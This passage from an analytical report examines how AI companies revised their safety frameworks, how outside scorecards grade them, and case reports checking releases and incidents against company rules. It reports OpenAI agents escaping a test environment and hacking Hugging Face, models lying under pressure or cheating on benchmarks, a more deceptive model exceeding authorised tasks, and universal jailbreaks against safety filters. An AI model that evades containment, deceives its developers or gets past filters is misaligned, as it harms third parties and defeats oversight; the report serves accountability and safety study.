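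Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then. In April 2026, after comments from readers, the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the July version, it says that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which states an intention but does not oblige it to pause. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But he wants to slow it down, and says that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

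Other revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company dropped its promise to show every ordinary employee the unredacted reports. It must still show them to at least 200 employees, and the others get versions with few redactions.

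A weaker promise can still lead to useful work. Version 3 introduced a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". One was to build an internal system that could find ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it already thought the goal was achievable when it set it. Such a goal can speed up work the company wants to do, but it can't replace a promise to stop, which matters most when the company would rather continue.

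### Changes elsewhere and clauses about competitors

Other companies have also loosened their frameworks, usually with less explanation. SaferAI compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the newer one drops several details. The older version defined a threshold for automated AI research partly as progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, while the newer one refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The newer version also replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", and a promise to update safety arguments with a statement that the company may do so if it thinks this is necessary.

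xAI made similar changes. In its February 2025 draft, it said that outside experts would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In the August version, xAI says it "may" notify them and no longer promises outside testing. It also dropped specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. SaferAI acknowledges that a company may shorten a public document while improving its internal practice, but without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

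In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised a team effort to look for new kinds of risk because its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". SaferAI found no such commitment in the 2025 version. Persuasion, for which OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" risk, is no longer among the framework's categories for regular testing.

The leading companies' frameworks also include clauses that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's newer framework, unlike the older one, lets the company justify a release by how little risk it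 adds to what competitors have already created. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold.

These clauses make some sense. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, withholding it prevents little harm, and a careful company may lose customers for little benefit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly notes that fixed thresholds can put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors are less strict. But every company can reason this way at the same time. Suppose three companies have filters that stop 95% of attacks, and one lets its filter weaken to 80%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the second company might go down to 81%, if it judged that overall risk would hardly change. A third company that isn't required to stay above its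 competitor could go down to 80%. If the first company then drops to 60%, the other two can lower their filters again, although neither would have done so on its own.

OpenAI's conditions make that decline slower and more visible, so its clause is safer than one that lets a company cite competitors' behaviour without explanation. The safest clauses would also raise a company's safeguards when a competitor's are better. Anthropic's newer policy includes such a clause, in which the company promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model until it has done so.

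### One change that looks like learning and one that looks like erosion

A change counts as drift if the rule no longer serves its published purpose. Anthropic's change to its testing schedule mostly passes this test, although at first it looks as if the company was excusing itself by relaxing a rule it had broken. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of its framework doubled the interval to six months.

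The deadline, however, was meant to catch dangerous abilities in time, and Anthropic reported that frequent rounds of testing had left its staff less time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. Its concern about quality had some basis, since it admitted in the same review that some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. A fourfold increase in computing power would still trigger a full assessment before the six months were over. The change would have been harder to defend if the six-month deadline had been the only trigger, because a company can train a much stronger model in less time than that.

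Until February 2026, a model crossed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for automated AI research if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than the company liked.

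Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a new one, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. That had been Anthropic's working definition of the higher of the old thresholds. For models above the new threshold, Anthropic now only recommends that the industry make a strong argument for safety, and no longer promises to make one unilaterally. The July 2026 version added that a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. But that version also counts a doubling of the pace that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

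Anthropic raised the threshold just as a model approached it, which looks like erosion. The company had good reason to dislike the old threshold, since nobody could say confidently whether a model had crossed it, and Karnofsky describes the pressure this put on staff. But that ambiguity was a reason to define the threshold better or to act as though the model had crossed it, as Anthropic did with biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic did keep part of the old rule's function. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy didn't yet require one, and its regular risk reports now cover similar material. However, the old rule required the company to show that it had made the risk acceptable, while under the new one it can report a high risk and still justify going ahead.

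## Scorecards of whether AI companies keep their commitments

Several groups have graded AI companies on whether they keep their promises. The graders mostly work outside the companies, so they depend heavily on what the companies publish about themselves. A high mark can therefore reflect thorough documentation rather than good safety work.

### The White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that made the eight White House promises in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024, so the scores don't describe the companies' current practice.

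One promise, for example, was to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. The White House didn't say what this meant, so the researchers required a company to identify such a team and to show in its documents that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. This makes the indicator a good test for nominal adoption. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work but got no point, because nothing showed that the team had any power. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made safety assessments part of preparing for a launch and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

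The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The worst result was for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's text lists Palantir among the eleven, but one of its charts gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.)

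Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to report that anyway. The study has no record of what the companies did before they signed, so it can't show how much the promises changed what they did.

### What a zero or a point means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Adobe attacks its own image generator, Firefly, to find weaknesses, but it got a zero for internal red-teaming because it didn't make clear which risks the tests covered. Apart from the promise to report publicly, the companies never agreed to publish such evidence.

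Secrecy can also be sensible, because a company that describes how it guards its weights may help thieves. The eleven companies that scored zero may still protect their weights, and some of them develop few models of their own. But each of the three points for protecting weights was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

Some points are equally uninformative. Anthropic got all four points for labelling AI-generated sound and images because it made no models that produce them. Without those four indicators, Anthropic's score would fall only from 80% to 77%, but the score of a company with 11 points, including four awarded for the same reason, would fall from 37% to 27%.

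A company can also earn a point for mentioning a practice in a document. Wang and colleagues write that only Anthropic showed it had a programme to detect insider threats, and their evidence was that Anthropic's own safety framework mentioned one. All sixteen companies got a point for having a forum in which to share information because they belonged to the same US government consortium. The researchers withheld a further point for sharing information about risks there because they couldn't tell whether any company did.

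The researchers were more generous when a company's actions conflicted. They gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company did, so that they could treat all the companies alike. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

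Some of these errors raise the scores and others lower them, so the true average could be higher or lower than 53%. The study is better evidence of how little the companies have disclosed publicly than of how many commitments they have broken.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, still listed this Summer 2026 edition as its latest in early December 2026.

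The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them. The table also gives the scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

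| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
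| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83%, but the institute's reviewers gave it only a C, mainly because the two groups were grading different things. Wang and colleagues looked for minimal evidence that a company had kept some fairly modest promises, while the institute's reviewers judged whether a company's practices were good enough for the dangers they foresee.

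Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in the second, but several of the drops were tiny. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a small drop may not reflect any change in conduct. xAI's score fell much further, but xAI didn't answer the survey this time, and reviewers can't easily tell whether a company has become less safe or is just disclosing less.

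The reviewers could look beyond a company's documents to its conduct, which Wang and colleagues' rules didn't allow. They thought Meta's whistleblower protection policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. Wang and colleagues gave zeros when companies disclosed too little. Zeros can penalise a company for justified secrecy, but leaving the subject out lets a company neglect it without lowering its grade.

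Grading companies on what they disclose can also put the more open ones at a disadvantage. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing of its models took place relative to its own use of them, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before such use. Companies that said nothing about the timing avoided that criticism, though some may have tested just as late. The disclosure doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much, since it still came first for risk assessment.

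Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that its panel includes prominent people who share its concerns. Less worried reviewers would probably have given higher grades for "existential safety", where no company scored above a D+.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models, even though those customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection is partly fair, because Mistral can't filter what people do with a model on their own computers. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, since Nvidia also releases downloadable models and has published one.

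### The Seoul deadline

Checking whether a company has published a framework is much easier than checking whether it follows one. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to release their risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, gives the deadline as 10 February. On 19 February, it reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The highest grade it gave was a B-, to Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

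The deadline still seems to have had an effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. METR (2025) had already listed twelve companies in March, including xAI with a draft, and listed the same twelve in December. So it appears that companies hurried to publish around the deadline, and that those that missed it felt little pressure afterwards.

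By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories at the time had published no framework, including all three Chinese ones, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Six of the eight were original signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none when the institute graded them in 2026.

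xAI came between the two groups. It gave itself until 10 May 2025 to finish its February draft, a date it missed, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version from xAI (2025) carries the date 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

In a simple count of frameworks, xAI's late document counts the same as any other. The institute's reviewers found no procedure in it linking a breached threshold to a release decision. But their evidence only ran to early June 2026, and xAI (2026) issued a revised framework on 30 June, so that criticism may be out of date.

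The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that the effectiveness of safety frameworks is uncertain and that companies have kept earlier promises unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that vague wording can also make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

### Do grades improve conduct?

A company can treat a scorecard as a formality. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published, partly because they thought it fair for companies to control their own scores. But this also lets a company raise its score by writing more. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting, and Apple met one of them. A fuller report on its models could have raised Apple's score from 13% to 33%. Publishing that report would have kept a promise and might have required some new tests, but it wouldn't necessarily have made Apple's models safer.

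The institute's index also includes some indicators that a company can satisfy without changing how it tests a model. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but got a D- in that area instead of an F, partly for signing safety commitments. These steps probably make little difference to a company's overall grade, because the reviewers can give them little weight. That discretion makes the index harder to game than a fixed list of indicators, but it also makes the grades harder for others to reproduce.

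Supporters of public grades argue that the grades give companies a reason to improve and critics something to use. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also said that more than half of them now answer it, after little interest at first. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had taken part for the first time, which gave the public new information. Five companies answered again in 2026.

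Some independent evidence comes from a study of an older index of how technology companies treat their users' rights. Kogen (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, read the index's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that strengthened their movements.

This evidence supports the claim that grades increase disclosure and help campaigners, but it doesn't show that they make products safer. Tegmark also has an interest in believing his survey works. Among the companies in both recent editions of the AI Safety Index, only Meta improved, and the reviewers noticed its attitude to advanced AI risks changing after new leaders took over. The other scores might have fallen further without the index, but nobody can tell from two sets of grades. The institute could learn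 more by announcing a new indicator a year in advance and checking whether companies adopt the graded practice faster than similar ungraded practices.

Graders can also test the models themselves instead of relying on what companies disclose. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that does this with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. But two newer Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A single grade for Google would obscure this difference. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes the results will start a "race to the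 top".

A company can't improve such results just by publishing another document, though it can train its models to do well on the specific tests. No test of a model can show whether the company guards its weights or would delay a release, so somebody has to look inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers how an outside reviewer could do so. A framework's promises are too open to interpretation to grade as written, so the company or a firm it hires could first turn them into specific procedures, known as controls. For example, a promise to protect the weights might become a rule that two named people must approve every copy. A reviewer with access to the company's records could then check whether both people had approved each one.

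## Case reports: AI releases and incidents checked against the company's own rules

Outsiders rarely see the internal records that such a reviewer would need, but they can compare a single release or accident with the rule the company had published at the time. Watchdogs, journalists and sometimes the companies themselves have done this several times since 2025. Critics and the company often agree on what the company did but disagree on what its rule required.

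### A disputed rule for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, because tests couldn't rule out that it could automate serious attacks. OpenAI added safeguards to make it harder for criminals to misuse the model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the rating also required safeguards against misalignment, which should stop a model from doing harm that nobody asked for, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The group said OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke its own framework, which California's SB 53 had required it to follow since January.

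OpenAI denied this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the company's position that the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It had already given the same interpretation in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. In a note there, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber model needed such safeguards when staff used it internally. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in later versions.

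The narrower rule is sensible in itself, since a model that can break into computers but loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to escape from its developer. But several critics found nothing ambiguous in the framework, including Mowshowitz, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, makes the Midas Project's case and notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release. OpenAI announced its interpretation in the system card of the model that needed it, so it benefited from a narrower rule without having published one first.

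OpenAI also had trouble showing that the model lacked autonomy. It admits in the system card that it has no robust test for this and relies on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's safety advisers, had confirmed the result. The evidence in the card is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, while its predecessor completed 8, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw the model make progress on hard problems over tens of hours. However, it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

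OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed that the model fell short on autonomy, even though it couldn't measure that properly either. OpenAI concedes that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's work only afterwards, would not have been adequate as a misalignment safeguard. If the company had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber ability, it would probably have had to improve the monitoring or restrict its staff's use of the model.

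The safeguards against misuse have a different weakness. Hired attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the filter on every request in a test set, and found six. The UK AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours that succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided that the hired attackers' jailbreaks were no reason to hold back the release and promised to fix them. The company argued that the filter was only one layer of protection and that it could still detect and ban users who got past the filter. That may be right, but OpenAI's test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it set no maximum failure rate, so it is hard to say what result would have broken the rule.

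### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained something rare, a numerical limit that could stop a release. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to say things it doesn't believe. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that it had designed the model for programming, so the limit didn't apply.

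Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with such models, because they act on a computer instead of only answering questions. For example, a programming assistant that falsely reports having run all the safety checks could do real damage. MASK may not measure that kind of lie well, which would be a fair reason to use another test for programming models. But xAI presumably knew when it published the framework that Grok Code Fast 1 was nearly ready. It could have written the exception into it, and readers would have known that the promise was narrower.

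xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but her comparison with the limit makes sense only if the model lied 49% of the time. In that case it complied by a single percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by about three points in either direction, so xAI could not be confident that the model was really below the limit.

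The limit is also generous. MASK is designed to provoke lies, so a model that lies in half of its test answers probably lies much less in ordinary use. Still, xAI had to decide that a model was safe enough at 50% but not at 51%, and a model with a strong tendency to deceive people can pass.

### Google's Deep Think update

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered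 it.

When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (a document much like a system card). The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, customers used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of an older one.

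Google's first answer is weak even if it was accurate. An update can improve performance without a new underlying model, for instance by letting the old one reason for longer, and Google's commitment covers such an improvement if it is large enough. The puzzle scores don't show whether this one was large enough, because they compare a special mode with the ordinary model, and skill at abstract puzzles may be a poor measure of skill at making weapons.

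Google's second answer makes a breach harder to establish. In the sentence Gallagher quotes, Google promises to evaluate an update but doesn't promise to publish the results, so it may have kept its promise privately. Even if it did, its first answer misled the watchdog about what it had tested. Google could easily resolve the case by saying which model Deep Think was using on 12 February and when it had tested that model.

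### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

A company's safety rules also apply to models it never releases. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had already seen several warning signs. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

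| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to the message board. On-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident. It makes repairs, and the evaluations later resume |
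| 8–13 July | The main attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that somebody has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it admits responsibility |

Two groups at OpenAI had therefore come across the message board before July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, but it was also evidence that models were evading their restrictions. In Snook's account of the helicopter shootdown in Iraq, each group likewise acted sensibly on what it knew, but nobody combined the information.

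OpenAI accepts more blame for the incident in the summary on its website than in its full technical report. In the summary, it writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that the full report has "could" instead of "should". With "could", OpenAI admits only that it missed an opportunity, not that it made a mistake.

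The models also ran under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. Part of this was justified, because a company can't measure how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. But a monitor that watches a test and alerts someone doesn't make the model less capable, so the need for a realistic test doesn't explain why these tests had none. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it ran them on most of its internal coding work and many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations.

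OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The monitors available in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the breach. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the evaluation continue.

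OpenAI has since changed how its staff must respond to alerts. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Auditors could have asked about these procedures before the breach, and the need for clearer rules suggests that OpenAI lacked good answers.

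The breach also bears on the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had warned in that model's system card that strong hacking ability could remove an obstacle to harm by a misaligned model inside the company. Five months later, its agents did such harm. This makes OpenAI's choice of the less cautious interpretation look worse, though it doesn't prove that the Midas Project interpreted the framework correctly. The breach involved other models, and the framework may treat a test differently from ordinary internal use.

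### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state makes these untested allegations on "information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party thinks are true but has not yet proved.

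The claim about internal policies matters most here because it describes a gap between policy and practice. The complaint's introduction doesn't identify the policies, so readers can't compare them with OpenAI's conduct. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Without those details, the incidents could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another serious breach.

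OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state disputes that OpenAI engaged constructively. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in September and says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions.

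Pusateri's first point has some support, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing. But what happened at other companies doesn't affect whether OpenAI followed its own policies. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May and June partly support him, because they show that some staff had seen agents evade their restrictions, but they don't show that senior managers knew.

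The two sides also describe the discovery differently. Bonta says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face, though Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain the internal policies and the messages staff exchanged in May and June, which would be much better evidence than either side's public statements.

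### Anthropic's report on its own speed

Anthropic's framework requires regular reports on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI will accelerate AI research beyond anyone's ability to keep it safe. The company's February 2026 report reached a reassuring conclusion about this risk. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it.

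Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

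From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI's help probably explained most of the increase. METR also compared the public August report with a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

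METR's estimate doesn't by itself contradict Anthropic's statement, because a company's progress can double without AI causing the whole increase. Suppose a company's yearly progress rises from 10 units to 20, and AI accounts for 6 of the 10 extra units. Without AI the company would still make 14 units, so AI has made it only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore have been right that AI had not doubled its speed and still have led readers to underestimate how fast it was moving. METR's comparison with the private material is stronger evidence, because it concerns what the company knew when it wrote the report.

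Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he did not address the charge of understatement but defended Anthropic's decision to redact much of METR's evidence. He accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all its evidence, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

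Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns models that can compress two years of progress into one. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the company appeared to have already crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

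The framework began counting expected progress only with its July revision, and this stricter rule let Anthropic say that it had met the threshold. METR's findings may have hastened the statement, although McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood. The filing was also addressed to investors, and misleading them carries legal risk. The practical consequences are modest because the current framework requires Anthropic to delay such a model only in narrow circumstances.

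*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also disclosed an unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous content. Anthropic then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thought that public reporting would discourage staff from deliberately loosening these safeguards, but staff could not object to this gap while they were unaware of it.

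Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. METR got access through a separate arrangement with the company, and that access led to a correction that Anthropic's own process had not produced.

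### Two models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also has the two clearest recent cases of a company acting on its own safety standards to its own disadvantage. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it would treat Astra, an unreleased model, as its first "Critical" model for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. This level is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, moved the model into isolated testing, strengthened the protection of its weights, and promised outside evaluation before wider deployment.

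OpenAI acted on a preliminary finding when it could have waited for a firmer one, as it had in February on the question of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. Goryachev, an AI governance consultant, praises the company for writing down a threshold in advance and keeping to it when the result was inconvenient.

That may give the framework too much credit. OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach less than three weeks earlier, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 states told OpenAI that summer to preserve its documents. OpenAI might have paused even without a framework. It attributes its new safeguards to the breach and, separately, to Astra's abilities. The restrictions also went beyond Astra's security. OpenAI paused a type of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run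 of that type was still on hold in late August.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

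This is good evidence that a safety test can block a launch at a leading company under heavy competition. Jain and the newspaper give a specific reason, the decision disrupted a planned release, and no law is known to have forced it. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. It would be harder to hold back a model that was excellent at its work but could help someone make a pathogen, because most customers would be happy with it.

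Outsiders can't tell which standard GPT-6.1 failed, or whether GPT-6.2 passed the same tests two months later. A model can also cause harm even if the company decides not to release it. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

### Which form each case takes

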